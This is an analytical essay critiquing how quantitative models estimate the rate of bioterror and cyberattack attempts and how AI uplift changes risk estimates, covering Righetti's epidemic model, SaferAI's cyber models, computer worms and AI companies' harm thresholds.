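PhDs make up 13% of the capable people in the model but account for 65% of the attacks. If they had the same R as science graduates, the baseline risk would fall from 0.2% to 0.08%. A single judgement about how much more inclined biologists are to attempt mass murder therefore more than doubles the baseline.

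Righetti's headline figure for baseline harm, 2,000 expected deaths a year, is the median of the simulations, but expected harm is the mean. The 90% interval runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths. If the simulated values follow a log-normal distribution, as this interval suggests, their mean is about 9,000. The interval for R contributes a good deal to the difference between the mean and the median, because a log-normal distribution whose 95th percentile is 100 times its 5th has a mean 2.7 times its median.

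### Eighty attempts against 13 recorded cases

Applied to everyone in the model, the chosen rates imply 0.045 attempts a year by PhDs, 0.6 by science graduates and 2.0 by others, for a total of about 2.6 a year, or roughly 80 over 30 years. By comparison, START recorded 13 cases involving biological agents other than toxins over a similar length of time, and few of those were attempts to start an epidemic.

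Unrecorded attempts could explain the difference. The record would have to include about one in six attempts if all 13 cases count, or about one in 30 if only two or three do. One in 30 is possible, but it has no better support than the similar ratio experts suggested for ricin.

So many missing cases are more plausible because an attempt needs to last only a month to count, and someone who gave up after five weeks might leave no trace. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in a month, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Of 80 attempts, about 26 would last three months, 13 would last six and six would last a year, so the count depends heavily on how much effort is required. The 13 six-month attempts match the 13 recorded cases only by coincidence, since most of the recorded cases involved a different aim.

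Righetti's estimate of laboratory success, L, is an average over everyone with the intention, including those who give up after a few months, so R has to count the people who try and fail. This conflicts with another possible explanation, that R describes only people capable of succeeding and that the rest rarely try because they know they would fail. That explanation would otherwise fit the record easily, because the 171,000 capable people would make 0.01 attempts a year, or one a century.

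Lowering the attempt rate for the "others" group is a simpler way to close much of the gap. This group accounts for three-quarters of the implied attempts but only 5% of the attacks, because so few of its members could succeed. START's data also suggest a lower rate. If half of the 13 cases involved people without a degree, the rate among 200 million people over 30 years would be about 1 in 900 million a year, roughly a tenth of the chosen rate. Using 0.001 per million for this group would reduce the implied total from about 80 attempts to 25 and barely change the risk of an epidemic. The comparison with the record is therefore a weak test of the model's risk estimate, which depends mostly on the one or two attempts expected from 150,000 PhDs over 30 years.

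The population was also smaller in the past. American universities awarded less than half as many science degrees a year in the late 1970s as they do now, so multiplying today's numbers by 30 years somewhat overstates the number of attempts the model would have predicted.

### Righetti's caveats and the reviewers' ranges

Righetti expects further research to reduce the uncertainty in R less than in the other parameters. One reason is that terrorism comes in waves. The model holds R constant, so it leaves these waves out. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and individuals with no link to a group carried out half of them. Heavy media coverage of a new virus, or one well-publicised attempt, might inspire others to try. COVID-19 does not appear to have increased al-Qaeda's or the Islamic State's interest in biological weapons, although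 Righetti notes that individuals may react differently.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in early 2025. They read a draft, spent about five hours on their own estimates, and gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for each parameter. They could then override the result of multiplying the parameters with an overall judgement, and revise their answers after seeing everyone else's.

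| | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Annual epidemic risk, Righetti | 0.15% | 0.02–1.4% |
| Annual epidemic risk, all 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.01–1% |
| Annual epidemic risk, six experts | 0.2% | 0.01–1% |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 146–35,000 |
| Deaths per year, all 11 reviewers | 2,000 | 100–68,000 |
| Deaths per year, six experts | 5,000 | 58–237,000 |

Each reviewer row shows the median of the answers for that percentile, so it doesn't show how much individual reviewers disagreed. For several parameters, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. Four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicals, partly because they tend to be more successful, while two argued the opposite. Another rejected the idea that people without a science degree are 30 times less likely than PhDs to make an attempt. If the four are right, the model's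 most influential assumption has the effect of education backwards.

The superforecasters gave somewhat higher attempt rates for all three groups. Their median range for science graduates was 0.01 to 1 per million, about three times Righetti's. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, 0.1 per million, matches the larger survey's median for non-experts. The two figures are not independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute had recommended these five superforecasters for the quality of their answers in that survey.

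The overall medians for epidemic risk differ from Righetti's by less than a factor of two, while the evidence for R alone allows a 600-fold range. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which Righetti acknowledges could have anchored them. If the draft already contained the inflated assassination figure, it also made a high attempt rate look better supported than it was.

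## How far the attempt rate moves AI risk figures

How much an error in the attempt rate changes an estimate of AI risk depends on whether the analyst states uplift as a ratio or in percentage points, and on whether AI also changes how many people attempt attacks. An attempt rate that is ten times too high therefore does not always make the risk estimate ten times too high.

### Ratios and percentage points

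Suppose AI multiplies the chance of success by k. The attack rate rises from λs to kλs, so the relative increase is k whatever the attempt rate is. The number of additional attacks per year, (k − 1)λs, depends only on the product λs, which the empty record limits to 0.06. If AI instead adds d percentage points to the chance of success, the attack rate becomes

λ(s + d) = λs + λd

The additional attacks, λd, are then proportional to the attempt rate.

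An average of 0.1 attempts a year with a 1% success rate would produce 0.001 successful attacks a year, and so would an average of one attempt a year with a 0.1% success rate. Fifty years without a successful attack would therefore fit both hypothetical cases equally well.

| Effect of AI | Attacks per year if λ = 0.1 and s = 1% | Attacks per year if λ = 1 and s = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 |
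| Success doubles | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Success rises by 10 points | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| Attempts double | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Attempts double and success rises by 10 points | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| One additional attempt a year | 0.011 | 0.002 |

Adding ten points gives the second case nine times as many attacks as the first. Increasing attempts by the same percentage has the same effect in both cases, but one additional attempt a year has a larger effect in the first, because each attempt there is more likely to succeed.

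A trial does not show whether to treat uplift as a multiplier or as a percentage-point increase. Suppose 5% of participants succeed with the internet alone and 25% succeed with AI. Treating this as a fivefold increase gives 0.005 attacks per year in both cases. Treating it as a 20-percentage-point increase gives 0.021 in the first case and 0.201 in the second, which is about 40 times the 0.005 estimate.

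The choice between applying a trial's result as a ratio and as a percentage-point increase is easier when the trial tests only one stage of an attack. For science graduates, Righetti's values for laboratory success (1%), the rest of the plan (26%) and a release becoming an epidemic (20%) multiply to a 0.052% chance that an attempt succeeds. If AI raises laboratory success to 11%, the overall chance becomes 0.57%. Both chances rise by a factor of 11, but the ten-point increase in laboratory success adds only about half a point to the overall chance. Adding all ten points to the overall chance would overstate the number of additional successful attacks by a factor of 19.

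This assumes that people who need AI to pass the laboratory stage do as well afterwards as those who would have passed without it. The people who need AI are probably less capable on average, but Righetti keeps the 26% unchanged by assuming that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for the difference.

### Righetti's AI scenario

Righetti's main scenario assumes that a trial finds AI lets an additional 10% of science graduates complete the laboratory work, and that expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. It also assumes that developers have added no new safeguards. Under these assumptions, the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%.

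Some of that rise comes from a higher attempt rate. Righetti doubles the rate for everyone except biology PhDs, reasoning that more people would try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Attempts per million people per year without AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
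| Attempts per million people per year with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Multiplying the central values directly, instead of running Righetti's simulations, gives nearly the same totals and makes it possible to separate the two effects.

| What AI changes | Annual risk of an epidemic | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15% | 1 |
| Attempts only | 0.19% | 1.2 |
| Laboratory success only | 0.68% | 4.4 |
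| Both | 1.13% | 7.4 |

On its own, the rise in attempts adds 0.04 percentage points. If AI also raises the chance of success, the same rise adds 0.45 points, about twelve times as much, because each new attempt is more likely to succeed. That is nearly half of the scenario's total increase, yet the doubling of attempts is a guess. Righetti warns that leaving out this interaction could lead to a large underestimate.

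AI also changes which group's attempt rate matters most. PhDs contribute most of the risk without AI, but with it science graduates contribute about 60% and PhDs about 20%. An error in the rate for science graduates therefore matters more with AI.

The relative increase in risk also depends on the attempt rates, because Righetti's groups gain different amounts from AI and the overall ratio depends on how attempts are divided among them. The rule that attempt rates do not affect the ratio applies to a single group in which everyone has the same chance of success. If everyone had the same attempt rate and AI did not change it, the risk would rise 11.6-fold instead of 4.4-fold, because the PhDs, who gain least, would make a smaller share of the attempts. Halving every group's attempt rate would not change either ratio.

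### The $100 billion line

Righetti's scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Valuing each at $8.75 million, a figure the US government uses in cost-benefit analysis, gives $105 billion. OpenAI uses a framework to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Righetti summarises the framework's threshold for "severe harm" as $100 billion and concludes that the scenario would qualify.

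The estimate is so close to that threshold that modest changes to the attempt rate bring it below. Halving the rate leaves 6,000 additional deaths a year, worth about $52 billion. Keeping the baseline rate but dropping the assumption that AI encourages more people to try leaves about 6,500, worth $57 billion. The reviewers' estimates were already below the threshold. The medians of all 11 reviewers imply 6,000 additional deaths a year, and those of the six subject experts imply 2,000, worth about $17 billion.

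However, the OpenAI definition that Righetti quotes can be met by either death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Six thousand deaths would still meet the first criterion. The second is harder to meet than Righetti's summary suggests, because $105 billion is not hundreds of billions and the value placed on a life is not usually counted as economic damage. The number of deaths is therefore the better test, and attempts would have to be 12 times rarer for the scenario to add fewer than 1,000 deaths a year.

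The evidence on attempts is consistent with a reduction that large. Once the assassination figure is corrected, three of the methods in Righetti's appendix point to about one attempt per 450 million person-years. Applying that rate to everyone, with no increase from AI, would cut the additional deaths from 12,000 to about 570.

Using means instead of medians, however, would raise the estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year, which is the difference between two medians. If the results are log-normal, the mean is about 9,000 deaths a year without AI and 79,000 with it. The additional 70,000 deaths would be worth roughly $600 billion, and halving the attempt rate would not bring that figure below $100 billion. Righetti's second scenario, in which AI also helps to discover new viruses, adds 50,000 deaths a year, worth about $440 billion. Halving the attempt rate there leaves $220 billion.

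It is also unclear whether a threshold for severe harm should apply to an annual average. A single epidemic in the first scenario kills 2.5 million people, which is severe however rarely it happens. The attempt rate can determine whether the scenario crosses the threshold if the threshold applies to expected harm per year, but not if it applies to the size of a single event.

### Attempts compared with success and harm

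Halving the chance of success or the number of deaths per epidemic would reduce expected harm as much as halving the number of attempts. But the factors differ in how uncertain they are. Righetti's 90% ranges for the baseline are as follows.

| Factor | 90% range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per million science graduates per year | 0.003–0.3 | 100 |
| People able to carry out an attack | 23,000–405,000 | 18 |
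| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 10–40% | 4 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000–10 million | 100 |

In a rough calculation, if the four factors are independent and log-normal, and the attempt rates of all groups rise and fall together, the ranges for attempts and deaths per epidemic each account for 40% of the variance in the logarithm of expected harm. The range for the number of capable people accounts for 16%, and the range for the chance of an epidemic accounts for 4%.

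Under these assumptions, the 90% range for expected harm spans a factor of about 1,400. Knowing both the number of capable people and the chance of an epidemic exactly would only narrow it to about 670. Better laboratory trials are still worthwhile, because they show how much AI changes the chance of success, but they would leave most of the uncertainty about total harm in place. (Righetti's published range for baseline deaths spans a factor of only 240, probably because the simulations draw each group's attempt rate separately, so high and low values partly cancel out.)

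The ranges for attempts and deaths are equally wide, but the evidence for the attempts range is weaker. For deaths, Righetti can use records of natural epidemics going back to 1600. The range for attempts is a judgement, based on sources whose baseline risks differed by a factor of 600. If the 90% range for attempts also spanned a factor of 600, attempts would account for 57% of the variance.

### How cyber models split the attempt rate

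SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the attempt rate by multiplying the number of people or groups who carry out a type of attack by the number of attempts each makes per year. This separates two possible effects of AI, bringing in new attackers and allowing existing ones to attack more often. The researchers first estimate each factor without AI, using threat intelligence and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviews the estimates. A panel of experts then gives a best guess and a range for each factor, given AI systems that can complete increasingly difficult test tasks.

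In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased expected damage. They measured how much each factor contributed by comparing the logarithms of the increases. If AI doubled the number of attackers, raised attempts per attacker by 20%, tripled the chance of success and raised damage per attack by 50%, expected damage would rise 10.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the number of attackers would account for 29% of that increase, attempts per attacker for 8%, the chance of success for 46% and damage per attack for 17%.

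The largest factor varied across the nine models, but it was never attempts per attacker. The attempt rate still matters because it also includes the number of attackers, and in the example the two together account for 37% of the increase. All four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty about total damage, so the attempt rate stands out less as a problem for cybercrime than for biological attacks.

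The estimates of attempts are still the least reliable part of these models. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against small businesses. For the others, Murray and colleagues used language models instructed to answer as experts. In the ransomware model, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit.

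The method also works poorly when an attack has never happened. If novice hackers have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline has no attackers and no attempts, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. Murray and colleagues say that choosing an absolute number of attempts for such an attack is a different problem from estimating a relative change. Catastrophic attacks usually have no precedent, so splitting the attempt rate into two parts leaves the analyst with two unknown numbers instead of one.

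For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start with an estimate of total damage, $500 billion a year, rather than estimating attempts from scratch. They divide the total among ten kinds of attack and choose numbers of attempts, success rates and damage per success that reproduce it. If one kind of attack causes $50 billion a year at $100,000 per success, there must be 500,000 successes a year, which could mean 50 million attempts with a 1% success rate or 500 million with a 0.1% rate. Raising the success rate by ten percentage points would add ten times as much damage in the second case. Total damage therefore doesn't determine how many attempts there are or how often they succeed, and the same is true of a record with no attacks.

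Anterola and colleagues' main result depends little on their baseline for total cybercrime damage. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in damage. The baseline has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Scaling the estimate to the low end gives about $14 billion, and scaling it to the high end gives about $136 billion. Both are far above the $1 billion they use for comparison. Their estimate for access restricted to approved users is much closer to $1 billion, and their verdict on it changes with the assumptions.

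They treat additional attempts as a fraction of the existing number, but they also point out that if AI agents carry out attacks without human help, the number of attempts may depend on what the agents can do and no longer on how many people want to attack. Historical counts of attackers would then be a poor guide to the attempt rate.

### Willingness to release a computer worm

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) separate the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to act and the damage they would do. They study worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves) that destroy or lock data. They consider what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the powerful software exploits that such worms need.

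Unlike biological attacks, worms have a track record from a period when they were easier to release. Individual hackers regularly launched major worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security stopped most of them. This is evidence that many people act when they have the means. However, most of those worms did less damage than the ones in the scenario, and people willing to cause a nuisance may not be willing to cause billions of dollars in losses.

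The number of willing people still matters a great deal. Halstead and Righetti's survey suggests there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. If AI made a quarter of them (2,500 to 25,000 people) capable, and one in 1,000 of those released a worm each year, there would be 2.5 to 25 attempts a year. If only one in 100,000 did, there would be 0.025 to 0.25. These two shares are illustrative, but the survey's respondents disagreed substantially about willingness, particularly that of governments.

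### Judging only the direction of change

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, also treat terrorism risk as the product of attempts, success and severity, but they assign no numbers to these factors. They ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous as AI improves. For each of three pathways, they judge how likely each factor is to rise.

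They think that skills learned in conflict zones are unlikely to increase attempts but likely to increase success, while AI help with planning is likely to increase both. They see a realistic possibility that AI-enabled coordination between groups would increase attempts, success and severity, and they have the least confidence in this pathway.

Kempkey and colleagues state that these judgements describe the direction of a change but not its size. This avoids false precision and can help identify which pathways deserve attention. But a 1% rise in attempts and a tenfold rise would both count as an increase, so the method cannot show whether the risk crosses a threshold or whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

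### Thresholds set by AI companies

AI companies' thresholds for biological risk do not settle the attempt rate either. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording in three companies' frameworks, and none of the wording they quote includes a number of attempts. OpenAI's "High" level concerns a model's capability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind's threshold requires additional expected harm "at severe scale", and Anthropic's framework calls for an argument that a model does not significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe.

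A company can test whether a model reaches OpenAI's level without knowing how many people would attempt an attack, but it needs that number to estimate expected harm. Suppose a model raises an attempt's chance of success by half a percentage point, and a successful attack kills a million people. If Aum Shinrikyo's was the only relevant attempt in 35 years, the attempt rate is 0.029 a year and the model adds about 140 expected deaths a year. With the 2.6 attempts a year that Righetti's rates imply, it adds 13,000. Two companies could run identical tests and reach opposite conclusions about whether the harm is severe because they assumed different attempt rates, and neither would have to disclose that this was why they disagreed.

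Some developers and researchers are working on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the overall conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If one claim is that there will be fewer than one attempt a year, and the evidence justifies only 60% confidence in it, better laboratory tests cannot raise confidence in the conclusion above 60%.

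### Separate factors or a direct forecast

Because attempts are hard to estimate, it may be better not to estimate them separately. In an online discussion of SaferAI's cyber models, a commenter named Fabien expected cybersecurity experts to do better if they were given a detailed description of an AI system and asked for the total annual risk. Fabien thought benchmark scores were weak evidence of the likely impact of a model such as Mythos Preview. Fabien also doubted that fixed factors could capture how people respond to one another, since attacks might multiply once profitable and defenders might spend more as losses grew.

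The objection about profit applies to the attempt rate. If AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, successful attacks rise tenfold if the number of attempts stays the same, but a hundredfold if attempts rise in proportion to the chance of success. A model that treats the attempt rate and the chance of success as independent leaves out this rise in attempts unless the analyst adds it by hand, as Righetti did by doubling the attempt rate.

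Jakub Krys, a co-author of the cyber models, replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about and had agreed more readily on the answers. Krys also cited a textbook on eliciting probabilities that refers to three studies favouring detailed questions, but noted that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. An expert who gives a single total has to account mentally for how attackers and defenders react, and different experts may imagine different scenarios without realising it. Estimating the factors separately also shows where the risk comes from.

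Krys conceded the main technical points: SaferAI's models assume that the factors are independent, and one fixed number of attacks per attacker does not capture how behaviour might change after the first attack. Statistical methods could link the factors, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each link is. Krys was also unsure whether asking narrow questions still helps once the answers are combined.

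Estimating each factor separately makes mistakes easier to find. A reader could find the error in Righetti's assassination figure only because Righetti had published the attempt rate and the evidence for it, rather than just a total risk of 0.15%. This is a stronger argument for the detailed method than agreement on narrow questions, because experts can agree on every factor they are asked about and still disagree about what the list of factors leaves out.

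Direct forecasts, especially of relative changes, are a useful check on the result. The annual risk rises sevenfold in Righetti's main scenario, sixfold using the median reviewer's answers and threefold using the median expert's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, whose respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates, the two AI milestones raised the median risk four- to fivefold. These scenarios are not identical, but their ratios differ much less than the baseline risks that different attempt rates produce. This would make sense if forecasters roughly agree on how much AI helps an attacker but agree much less on how many attackers there are.

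Krys said that SaferAI would like to use both approaches in future, with direct forecasts used to calibrate the detailed models and find where they are unrealistic. Halstead and Righetti have already done something similar for computer worms. In their risk model, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. Survey respondents, who estimated the risk directly, put the total three to five times as high with AI as without it. Halstead and Righetti report that the two results broadly agree on the order of magnitude, but the respondents had read an early version of the analysis, so their estimates were not an independent check.
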